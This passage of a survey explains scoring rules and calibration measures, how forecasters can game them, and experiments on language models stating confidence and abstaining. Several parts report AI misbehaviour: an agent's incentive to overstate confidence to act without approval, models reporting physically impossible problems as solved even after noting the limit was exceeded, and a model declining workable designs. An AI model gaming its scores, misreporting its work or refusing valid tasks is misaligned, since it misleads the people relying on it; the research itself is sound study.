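| Profit on the tent | Beliefs that lead to a report of 80% |
|---|---|
| $1 | 70% to 80% |
| $4 | 60% to 80% |
| $25 | 30% to 80% |
| $64 | 0% to 80% |

The client could narrow the range by paying more for accuracy, but this is expensive. The width of the range is proportional to the square root of the ratio of profit to payment, so halving the width requires quadrupling the payment.

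The client could also remove the threshold and rent the tent with a probability equal to the report. With a $4 profit, the forecaster's best report is then two percentage points above her belief (or 100% for beliefs above 98%), and the client can easily subtract those two points. But the client would sometimes rent a tent when the chance of rain is 10%, and sometimes go without one when it is 90%.

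Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that an AI agent has the same kind of incentive to overstate its confidence if its reward depends on both its calibration and how often it may act without approval.

The conflict can arise even when the forecaster has no interest in the decision beyond her score. Suppose a client can fund one of two projects and asks an expert how likely each is to succeed. The client will fund the project with the higher forecast and score only that forecast, since nobody will know how the other project would have gone. The expert believes project A has a 60% chance of success and project B has a 10% chance. If she says so, the client funds A and her expected Brier loss is 0.24. If she instead reports 0% for A and 10% for B, the client funds B, her false report about A is never scored, and her expected loss is 0.09. She gets a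 better expected score by steering the client to a project she expects to fail, because its outcome is easier to predict.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that no strictly proper scoring rule solves this problem for a client who simply acts on the reports, as Lovén and colleagues explain. Chen and colleagues (2014) found a way out, which is for the client to choose at random, with some chance of each option, and to divide each score by the chance of the option that was chosen. For example, the client might fund the better-looking project with a 95% chance and the other with a 5% chance. If the client funds the other one, its score counts 20 times. The expert's expected loss is then the sum of her expected losses on the two projects, whichever looks better:

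0.95 × (loss on one)/0.95 + 0.05 × (loss on the other)/0.05

On average, her report no longer affects which forecast counts. Her expected loss is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 if she reports honestly, and it rises to 0.69 if she reports 0% for A.

This remedy requires the client to actually fund a project that looks worse one time in 20, despite the temptation to back out once the reports are in. Making the bad choice rarer also makes the payments more extreme, since a 1% chance requires multiplying the score by 100. The remedy seems reasonable for choosing between two versions of a web page, but not between two surgical procedures.

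If the client needs to know only how good the recommended project is, the client can instead pay the expert a share of the proceeds. She then wants the client to fund A. Lovén and colleagues cite a result by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) that when reports determine the decision, the client can elicit only how good the recommended option is expected to be.

### Reports that change the event

A published forecast can change what it predicts. If a newspaper reports that a bank is likely to fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study what a forecaster should report in such cases. They do so partly because some researchers have proposed building AI systems that only make predictions.

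Suppose that when the forecaster reports p, the probability of the event becomes 0.4 + 0.4p. If she reports 50%, the probability is 60%, so her report is wrong as soon as people hear it. The only report that is still right after she has made it is p = 0.4/0.6, or 67%. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a report a fixed point and treat it as the honest one. But it doesn't have the best expected score:

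| Report | Resulting probability | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 67% | 67% | 0.222 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.208 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The expected Brier loss is still q(1 − q) + (p − q)², but she can now reduce the first term too, by making the event more certain. Reporting 100% puts her forecast 20 points too high, but it also raises the probability to 80%, where the event is easier to predict. Under the log rule, a report of 100% would risk an infinite loss, so her best report is about 82%, which brings the probability to about 73%.

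Under the Brier rule, when the probability changes by a points for each point of the report, the best report satisfies

p\* − q = a(p\* − ½)

unless it is forced to 0% or 100%. When forecasts are self-fulfilling, a is positive and she exaggerates. When they are self-defeating, as when a warning about an epidemic makes people stay at home, a is negative and she moves towards 50%. If the probability is 0.9 − 0.4p, for instance, the honest report is 64%, but she does best to report 61%, which makes the probability 66%.

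Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this problem for some forms of influence. They also show that if the influence is smooth and in a certain sense random, the best report is almost never honest, leaving aside reports of 0% and 100%. They simulated 948 random forms of influence on an event with five possible outcomes under the Brier rule, and the average Euclidean distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. In these toy examples, the forecast could strongly influence the event. Most real forecasts have much less influence, and a forecaster who doesn't know how people will react can't exploit it.

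For a yes/no event, a client who knows the maximum influence can choose a rule that makes the error as small as desired. In terms of the convex curve G from which every proper rule comes, the gap between the best report and the resulting probability is

p\* − q = a·G′(p\*)/G″(p\*)

An exponential curve keeps the last fraction small everywhere. With G(p) = e^(40p), the forecaster in the example reports 68.3%, and the probability becomes 67.3%.

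This rule is hard to use in practice. A misreport near 67% lowers the expected score nearly 800 times as much as an equal misreport near 50%, so if $100 depends on accuracy at 67%, only about 13 cents depends on it at 50%. A forecaster would have little reason to take care over questions near 50%, and a model trained on this score might learn them badly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a small error has penalties that vary this way. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every form of influence up to a given strength.

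Even if a scoring rule ensured honesty, a forecaster could still choose between reports when more than one would be honest. In one example, a newspaper publishes a forecast of the probability of a bank run, which itself affects whether the run happens. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 10%, which makes a run less likely.

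Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also consider forecasters who don't try to exploit their influence. Such a forecaster reports the probability that resulted from her last report, treating it as fixed. In the first example, if she starts at 50%, her next reports are 60%, 64% and 65.6%, approaching the honest 67%. Prediction markets have a similar effect when each trader is too small to move the price much, because no trader gains by trying to change the event. In the bank example, a forecaster who keeps updating this way will settle near 10% if her first report is below 60%, and near 90% if it is above.

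## Repeated forecasts and feedback

A client with a year of forecasts can check whether the events given a 70% chance happened 70% of the time, which a single forecast can't show. But calibration measures such as the ECE aren't proper scoring rules, and a forecaster paid to do well on them can often improve her result by misreporting. She has more ways to do this if she sees each result before making the next forecast.

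### Rewarding calibration alone

Suppose a forecaster correctly assigns a 90% probability to half of her claims and 50% to the rest. If she reports those probabilities, her expected Brier loss is 0.09 on the first half and 0.25 on the second, for an average of 0.17. If she reports 70% for every claim, she is still perfectly calibrated, because 70% of them come true, but her average loss rises to 0.21. People using her forecasts can no longer tell which claims are 90% likely and which are 50% likely.

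In the long run, her ECE is zero whether she reports honestly or says 70% every time. Over a limited number of questions, however, saying 70% every time gives her a lower average ECE. With 100 questions, the average is about 0.033, compared with about 0.045 for honest reports. Chance moves the observed frequencies away from her forecasts in both cases, but good and bad luck partly cancel when all the forecasts are in one large group.

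A forecaster who sees her results can also make a bad record look better calibrated. In Minding Our Way's *Calibration tools & perverse incentives*, a blogger who keeps a book of personal predictions describes feeling an urge, when too few of the 80% predictions have come true, to take something more than 90% likely and record it as 80%. If only five of ten such predictions came true, adding 30 that the forecaster believes are 90% likely brings the expected frequency up to 80%. This improves the calibration graph but makes the forecasts worse, because recording each added prediction at 80% instead of 90% raises its expected Brier loss by 0.01.

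*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of three-day weather cycles in which such repairs work perfectly. The first day has a 50% chance of rain, the second is always dry, and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 300 days, the 100 uncertain days rarely split evenly between wet and dry, so her ECE is about 0.013 on average.

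A strategic forecaster also says 50% on the first day. If it rains, she says 50% again on the second day, which she knows will be dry. If the first day is dry, she says 50% again on the third day, which she knows will be wet. Every cycle then adds one wet day and one dry day to the 50% group, so her ECE is exactly zero. Her average Brier loss is 0.167, twice that of the honest forecaster.

### Calibration without knowledge

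The strategic forecaster knew something about the weather, but a forecaster can be calibrated without any such knowledge. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that she can achieve this in the long run, whatever sequence of events occurs, if she chooses her forecasts partly at random.

She has to randomize. If she followed a fixed rule, an opponent who knew it could make it rain whenever she reported less than 50% and keep it dry whenever she reported 50% or more, so her forecasts would be at least 50 points off on average. If she randomizes, the opponent may know her method and her whole record but has to choose the weather before seeing which number she draws.

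In *Forecast Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart explain such results by a single idea, which is to choose forecasts so that the expected track record can only improve. In a simplified version, the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. So far, it has rained on 46% of the days when she said 40%, 6 points more than forecast, and on 47% of the days when she said 50%, 3 points less than forecast. If it rains today, saying 40% would make her record at 40% worse, while saying 50% would make her record at 50% better. A dry day would do the reverse. She therefore says 40% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds. These probabilities are inversely proportional to the two gaps, so the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel, whether it rains or not. The remainder depends on the distance between 40% and 50%, and she can shrink it by using a finer scale.

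Such a pair of neighbouring forecasts always exists unless one of her forecasts is exactly right. It can't rain too rarely when she says 0%, or too often when she says 100%, so the error must change sign somewhere in between.

The method is slow: according to Haghtalab and colleagues, the total error under Foster and Vohra's algorithm grows as the two-thirds power of the number of forecasts, so cutting the average error to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many forecasts. But because the method eventually works, a good calibration score doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything, however long the record. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) conclude that clients should test for expertise with the Brier score.

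They also show that a client can calibrate the forecasts herself. Each time the forecaster says 80%, for example, the client replaces it with the frequency of rain so far on days with that forecast. In the long run, this removes the part of the Brier loss that comes from miscalibration and keeps the forecaster's resolution, the skill of sorting days by their chance of rain. The client can't add resolution this way, so it makes more sense to pay the forecaster for resolution than for calibration.

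The choice of proper rule matters less for calibration than for resolution. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that forecasts whose calibration error tends to zero under the Brier rule are also calibrated under every bounded proper rule. Anyone who bases decisions on those forecasts has no long-run regret, meaning that no fixed reinterpretation of them would have led to better decisions. Resolution doesn't carry over similarly. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecast sequences, the second of which scores at least as well as the first under the Brier rule but worse under the spherical rule.

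### Truthful calibration measures

Someone comparing forecasters may still want a number for calibration alone. Haghtalab and colleagues ask whether any such measure avoids rewarding misreports. They call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true chance of each next event gets the lowest expected penalty, or close to it, by stating that chance. More exactly, a measure is (α, β)-truthful if, for every way the events could be generated,

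honest forecaster's expected penalty ≤ α × lowest achievable expected penalty + β

A measure that gave everybody zero would count as truthful, so they add two conditions. A measure must be complete: if a forecaster states the correct chance on every toss of the same coin, the average penalty must tend to zero as the number of tosses grows. It must also be sound, so that the average penalty for always stating the wrong chance does not tend to zero. The Brier loss is perfectly truthful and sound but not complete, because someone who correctly says 50% for a fair coin loses 0.25 on every toss.

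Haghtalab and colleagues compared existing measures by looking for sequences in which honest forecasts score badly. In the table, T is the number of forecasts, and the penalties are averages per forecast.

| Measure | Complete? | Lowest penalty in the bad case | Honest penalty in the same case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Yes | 0 | A fixed amount, however large T is |
| Smooth calibration error, distance from calibration | Yes | 0 | About 1/√T |
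| U-calibration error | Yes | About 1/T | About 1/√T |
| Brier and other proper losses | No | None, since honesty is always best | |
| Subsampled smooth calibration error | Yes | Always within a constant factor of the honest penalty | |

The ECE does so badly because its exact form groups only identical reports. Suppose the true chances on 1,000 days are all different but lie between 49% and 51%. An honest forecaster never repeats a number, so every group contains one day and is off by about 50 points, which gives an ECE of about 0.5. If she says 50% every day, her ECE is about 0.013. Wide bins mostly avoid this problem, but they don't prevent the repairs in the three-day cycle.

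Smooth calibration error pools reports that are close together, so a tiny change in a report can't change the error much. A forecaster can still lower it by misreporting to offset earlier errors, even in sequences that aren't contrived. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that over T forecasts of any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0% and 100%, a strategic forecaster can keep the total error to a power of log T, while an honest forecaster's grows at least as fast as √T.

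They propose computing the smooth calibration error on a random half of the days and averaging over all possible choices of days. In the three-day cycle, such a selection often includes a wet first day without the dry second day meant to offset it. The forecaster doesn't know which of her past errors will count, so she can gain little by correcting for them. Honest forecasting then gives a penalty within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The proof doesn't establish the size of that constant, so a forecaster might still be able to reduce her penalty noticeably by misreporting.

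*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) applies the same subsampling to a measure based on the decisions people make using forecasts. When the true chances include some random variation, the penalty for honest forecasts can exceed the lowest possible penalty by a factor that grows only slowly as that variation shrinks. The paper also proves that some factor of this kind is unavoidable for this measure.

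A calibration measure can be perfectly truthful when the forecaster must submit all her forecasts before she sees any results. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that simple constructions achieve this while remaining complete and sound. In one of its examples, a doctor estimates the risk that each tumour is dangerous. Under an ordinary calibration measure, the doctor has a reason to change those estimates to make them look better calibrated. Tests of language models usually fit this setting, since the model answers the questions without learning how it did on earlier ones.

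Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound measure can be perfectly truthful when results arrive one at a time. Their simplest argument covers measures that ignore the order of the days. Suppose a fair coin decides whether it rains on each of the first ten days, and it then rains for certain on the next ten. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the first ten days are all dry. If that happens, an honest forecaster has given a 50% chance of rain on ten dry days, and she then says 100% for the ten wet ones. If she keeps saying 50% instead, her record has ten dry days and ten wet ones at 50%, which looks perfect. Over a long enough sequence, any complete and sound measure must give the second record a lower penalty. A forecaster who is honest except in this rare case therefore has a slightly lower expected penalty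 than one who is always honest. The general proof also covers measures that depend on the order. It changes a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one day by day and shows that at least one of these changes must let a forecaster gain by being dishonest.

The gain from misreporting can be extremely small. Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for chance variation from a measure such as smooth calibration error, and count any result below zero as zero. An honest forecaster then almost never has a penalty that misreporting could reduce. They also add a small multiple of the Brier loss, which penalizes every misreport. The ratio of the honest forecaster's penalty to the lowest possible penalty then approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as T grows.

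However, the allowance can hide consistent overstatement. In one permitted version, the allowance after T forecasts is T to the power −1/4, which is 0.1 after 10,000 forecasts and still 0.03 after a million. If a forecaster overstated every probability by 9 percentage points, only the small Brier term would reflect it for the first 10,000 forecasts. A smaller allowance would reveal the overstatement sooner but weaken the guarantee of truthfulness.

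### Reputation weights

A client with several forecasters often averages their reports, giving more weight to forecasters who have done well. The forecasters may then care more about their weight than about any payment. Roughgarden and Schrijvers study this case in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017). They call a rule for updating the weights incentive-compatible if a forecaster's best response in every round is to report her true belief.

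Suppose that after each round the client multiplies a forecaster's weight by 1 − η × loss, where η is a small positive number that sets how quickly weights change. Her expected new weight falls linearly with her expected loss, so she wants to minimize that loss. Under the Brier loss, she does this by reporting her belief, but under absolute error she does best to report 100% whenever she thinks the event is more than 50% likely, as under the linear score.

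Even with the Brier loss, a different formula for the weights can bring the incentive to misreport back. A common alternative multiplies the weight by e^(−η × loss). The best report then satisfies

p\*/(1 − p\*) = q/(1 − q) × e^(η(2p\* − 1))

With η at 0.5, a forecaster who believes 70% maximizes her expected weight by reporting 75%. Because weight depends exponentially on loss, a given reduction in loss adds more weight when the loss is already low, which makes it slightly more attractive to gamble on a very low loss. Her expected weight is only about 0.1% higher than if she reported 70%, so she would hardly notice the benefit in one round.

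*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) argues that reputation is relative, so forecasters should care about their share of the total weight. Caring about share creates a different distortion. For example, two forecasters have equal weights, and one always says 50%. The client updates the weights with the first formula, using the Brier loss and η = 0.5, and then rescales them to add up to 1. If the other forecaster believes the probability is 70%, she maximizes her expected share by reporting about 66%. Each further gain in weight adds less to her share than the one before, so she behaves as if she were risk-averse.

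A suitable update avoids this by comparing each forecaster with the group:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (her loss − weighted average loss))

The weights always add up to 1 without rescaling. With the Brier loss, honest reporting is the best strategy, for the same reason as in the lottery Witkowski and colleagues designed for forecasting contests.

The 2020 paper also proves that algorithms of this kind have low regret, meaning here that the client's average loss ends up close to that of the best forecaster in hindsight. It supports its results with experiments on data from a prediction contest on the news site FiveThirtyEight. Incentive compatibility makes this guarantee more valuable. As *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) points out, the client then does nearly as well as the forecaster with the best beliefs, whereas an ordinary guarantee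 covers only the best reports, which could all be distorted.

### Feedback to human forecasters

People rarely calculate which report would score best under a calibration measure, so the more practical question is whether seeing results makes their stated probabilities more accurate. A forecaster can receive outcome feedback, which is only what happened each time, or calibration feedback, which is how often her claims at each level of confidence came true.

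If only 70% of the claims a forecaster makes with 80% confidence come true, she needs about 84 such claims before the gap is twice the standard error. Few people keep such a count in their heads, but they can record it in a table of results.

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) ran two experiments with a total of 24 participants. In the first, participants completed 11 sessions of 200 probability assessments, each followed by detailed feedback. They improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The second experiment had only three sessions and showed the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

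The researchers never told participants any correct answers, so learning facts can't explain the improvement. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of the trained participants three months to a year later and compared them with 12 untrained people and eight researchers and assistants who had studied overconfidence. Everyone answered 500 two-choice questions, such as which of two cities has more people, and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that each answer was right.

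| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Calibration error (mean squared gap) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given 100% | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Of those, correct | 85% | 96% | 97% |

The experts seem to have tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that they became underconfident, and they were no better calibrated than the untrained group. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also warn against reading too much into the trained group's result, which may have been good partly because the test was about as difficult as the ones they had trained on. When questions got easier, all three groups raised their confidence too little. The trained group's confidence rose by only 30% as much as their accuracy, compared with 37% for the untrained group and 60%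 for the experts. Training seems to have taught people to lower their stated confidence, but to have done little to help them see which answers deserved more.

*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared the types of feedback directly. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before the last three. Outcome feedback had very little effect, and resolution feedback did little more. Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced the tendency to give probabilities that were too high. The improvement again came in a single step, between the second and third sessions.

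Participants who received calibration or resolution feedback also started using fewer different probabilities. This can improve a calibration score without any gain in knowledge, as with the forecaster who says 70% every time. But it probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, since the resolution group made the same change and performed almost the same as the outcome group.

Results from other experiments are more mixed. When Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) asked people to forecast stock prices, calibration improved in every feedback group, including the one that saw only outcomes. Skill improved only among participants who received calibration feedback with an overall accuracy score, or who saw the outcomes in the same format as their forecasts. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that feedback on performance reduced overconfidence. Feedback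 about the subject matter made people better at telling true claims from false ones, but also more overconfident. Their results fit Murphy's separation of calibration from resolution, and suggest that improving both requires both kinds of training.

A forecaster who gets no feedback can be poorly calibrated without being irrational. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a forecaster with coherent beliefs always expects to be calibrated if she learns every outcome before her next forecast. If she doesn't learn the outcomes, she expects to be calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. Someone answering 500 questions about city sizes might reasonably suspect that if her memory is wrong about one, it will be wrong about many. Kadane and Lichtenstein still think the usual findings of overconfidence are sound, but they doubt that training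 people to be calibrated is worth the effort.

### Twelve rounds with language models

In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring and feedback affect a probability that a language model states. The model has to judge whether chips come from a mostly red urn or a mostly blue one. It sees one chip, and another participant reports the colour of a second. These reports are true 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this and has to state how reliable the participant is. A reliability of 50% would mean the reports carry no information.

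The study mainly tests whether models ignore people because of how the prompt describes them, so the prompt gave the participant one of four descriptions, with 30 sessions for each. In the repeated version, a session had up to twelve rounds with the same participant, under one of three sets of rules. In the first, the stated reliability was not scored. In the second, the prompt said that each stated reliability would earn 1 minus its Brier loss, but the model never learned which reports were true. The third used the same scoring and also showed the model the participant's chip after every round.

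GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the study's two OpenAI models, ran all three versions for twelve rounds at low reasoning effort. The last column shows what its reports would earn on average if 80% of the participant's reports were true, assuming a constant 0.81 for the unscored version.

| Rules | Stated reliability | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Unscored | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Scored, truth hidden | 0.50 throughout | 0.75 |
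| Scored, truth revealed | From 0.51, rising to 0.76 | 0.81 |

Describing the scoring rule to the model without showing it any results made its reports score worse under that rule. With this prompt, it reported exactly 50% in 97% to 100% of first rounds. The Brier rule is proper, so 50% isn't the best report for anyone who believes the participant is 80% reliable. The model's reports may honestly reflect ignorance, or it may favour a report that earns 0.75 whatever happens, as several of Danz and colleagues' students did. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

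Other models responded differently when the truth stayed hidden. The larger OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stated 50% in 60% to 87% of sessions, depending on the description, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 73% to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the other way, from 50% to 90% of sessions without scoring to 10% to 27% with it. Claude Opus 5 never stated 50% in the main experiment, and scoring didn't change that. (For these four models, the versions without revealed truth lasted four rounds.)

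When the models could see the truth, their estimates moved towards the right answer. Both OpenAI models and Sonnet started near 50% and ended between 74% and 80%. Opus started between 79% and 90%, depending on the description, and its higher estimates came down. The models that started near 50% followed Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a true report as (true reports so far + 1)/(all reports so far + 2). With a participant who is right 80% of the time, this rule gives an average estimate of 75% in the twelfth round and an average score of 0.809 over all twelve. Arnold and colleagues report 0.808.

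Outcome feedback worked better here than it did for Benson and Önkal's forecasters, probably because the task was much easier to learn. Every outcome concerned the same unknown number, and the whole record was in the prompt, so the model only had to count. Its parameters stayed fixed between rounds, unlike in training, where a score also acts as feedback.

The experiment also used the same true reliability of 80% in every scored session. A model that trusted everyone at 81% from the start would have beaten the ones that learned from the evidence, but only because the participants happened to be about that reliable. With a participant who was right half the time, the same trust would score about 0.65 a round, less than the 0.75 for always saying 50%. Sessions with less reliable participants would test whether the models lower their trust in response to evidence as well as raise it. So far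 only Opus has had a reason to lower its trust, and only by a few points.

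## Telling a language model how it will be scored

A client can describe a scoring rule to a language model in the prompt, as Arnold and colleagues did with the Brier rule in their urn game. If the model isn't also trained with the rule, the rule can affect its reply only through the prompt. Most such experiments use a simpler rule than Brier, under which the model either answers a question or abstains.

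### A penalty that sets a threshold

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can gain a point by guessing at no risk to its score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They propose that the prompt state a confidence threshold t and the scoring rule, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Some mathematics contests and national exams use similar penalties.

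If the model's belief that its answer is right is q, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q − t. Answering therefore beats the 0 for abstaining exactly when q is above t. For a model with a belief of 70%:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
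| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.4 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −2.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would pay for any belief above 67%.)

Some earlier tests penalized wrong answers without saying so in the prompt. A large penalty then favors cautious models and a small one favors bold models, so the ranking depends on a number the models weren't given. When the prompt states the penalty, a single model can be the best at every threshold.

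Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, return to the argument that grading by accuracy rewards guessing. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Kalai and colleagues now use an equivalent form of the rule that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for abstaining. Multiplying the earlier scores by 1 − t and then adding t produces these scores, so the best reply is the same.

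The rule reveals much less than a stated probability would. With a threshold of 75%, a model that is 76% sure should answer, and so should one that is 99% sure. This is a single umbrella decision from Schervish's construction, and it shows only which side of t the belief lies on. Asking the same question at several thresholds narrows the range.

### Larger penalties with little effect

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models questions from three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which varied from 0 to 100 points. A penalty of 10 makes answering worthwhile only above 91% confidence, and a penalty of 100 only above 99%.

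The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is correct, because the penalty for a mistake doesn't affect the chance of making one. Telling them to use this confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then calculated how the models would have scored if a program had read the stated confidence and abstained whenever it was below the threshold. These are some of the results for Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and adjusted for the size of the penalty:

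| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched it | Score | Score with the program's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The models clearly didn't act on the confidence they stated, but that confidence may not have been worth acting on. Its ECE on this benchmark was between 0.47 and 0.85. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0, better than any of the ten did even with the program. A model that wrote "90%" beside every answer would also have gained from the program, since it would then have abstained every time.

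Moon reports that four leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, though, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstains.

A penalty might not change a model's replies because the model has no usable estimate of its chance of being right, or because it has a good estimate but fails to work out which reply has the best expected score. An experimenter can test for the first problem by asking for the model's estimate separately, and for the second by supplying the probability. A prompt that describes abstention may also make declining more likely regardless of the penalty, which could be mistaken for a response to it. To check for this, the experimenter can change the threshold while keeping the rest of the wording the same.

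### Reminding a model that it may decline

Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, taken from three stages in the training of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The questions were short factual ones. Some prompts gave only the rule in Kalai and colleagues' later form, and others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." On 500 questions, the average abstention rates were:

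| Prompt | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention by 71 percentage points at the 75% threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention slightly with the line and by about 5 points without it, although a higher threshold should never make a model answer more often. Other wording changes also had a larger effect than the threshold. The model abstained 55% of the time when told it could abstain but given no threshold, and 24% of the time when given a rule stated as point penalties at t = 75%.

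Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But four other models abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions when they saw the added line, and raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Moon also checked individual questions. If a model declines a question at a 50% threshold, its confidence in its answer must be below 50%, so it should also decline that question at 75%. Without the added line, the models broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%. Fixed beliefs can't explain such decisions, though the stated threshold might have changed the models' estimates.

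A similar problem affects the results in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026). Yang and Wang gave 12 models engineering problems, some of which were physically impossible. In one type of impossible problem, a turbine disk spins faster than its burst speed, so the requested stresses don't exist. A good reply would be "cannot solve", but the models often returned numbers and reported the problem solved.

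One version of the prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "cannot solve" and −9 for a wrong answer, and told the model to answer only if it was more than 90% confident. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, and Claude Opus 5 also rejected all 18, up from 9. Neither rejected any of the possible disks. After a correction for the 40 comparisons in the study, only the gain for Opus 4.8 was statistically significant. On another type of problem, a steel beam under load, the prompt made Claude Haiku 5.5 reject 16 of 20 workable designs, so it had become more likely to decline without getting better at recognizing impossible beams.

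Yang and Wang point out that their prompt both sets a penalty and draws attention to declining. They used only one size of penalty, so their results can't separate the two effects. Another of their experiments suggests that wording could account for much of the gain. The ordinary instructions told the model to decline if it couldn't give a valid answer. When the instructions told it to decline if any requested quantity had no valid value, with no mention of points, Opus 5 rejected 17 of the 18 impossible disks instead of 13, and 10 of 20 impossible beams instead of 3. (Opus 5 had rejected only 9 of the disks with the ordinary instructions nine days earlier, so even the baseline isn't very stable.)

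### Whether the model has a usable estimate

The models tested on engineering problems could often judge whether a design was possible, even when they failed to act on that judgment. Yang and Wang wrote 40 new impossible problems and asked Opus 5 for full answers, using the clearer instructions about when to decline, and it accepted 21 of them. When they asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it rejected all 40 and made no mistakes on the 40 possible designs. In 10 of the 21 replies that accepted an impossible problem, it wrote that the load or speed exceeded the limit and then reported the problem solved. The short question is a different task, so it doesn't show what the model had worked out while writing a full answer. But an inability to judge feasibility can't explain these failures.

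Moon's small models also had some usable information about their own accuracy. In a fresh conversation, Moon asked each model whether its earlier answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to the option for "correct". Moon then used questions with known answers to convert these figures into calibrated probabilities. A program answered only when the calibrated probability was above the threshold. It answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, whereas the models with the "I abstain" line answered between 7% and 9% at all three thresholds.

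At the 50% threshold, the program scored 0.092 more per question than always abstaining, and the models with the "I abstain" line scored 0.025 more. Answering all the questions the models would get right, and no others, would have scored 0.237 more. At the 75% threshold, the program had no clear advantage over the added line. The program also depended on being calibrated on similar questions. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set about less well-known subjects, it scored worse than always abstaining at the 75% threshold.

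*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that confidence affects abstention. The researchers gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained only 4% of the time. The models first chose one of four answers, and the researchers measured their confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining, and advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

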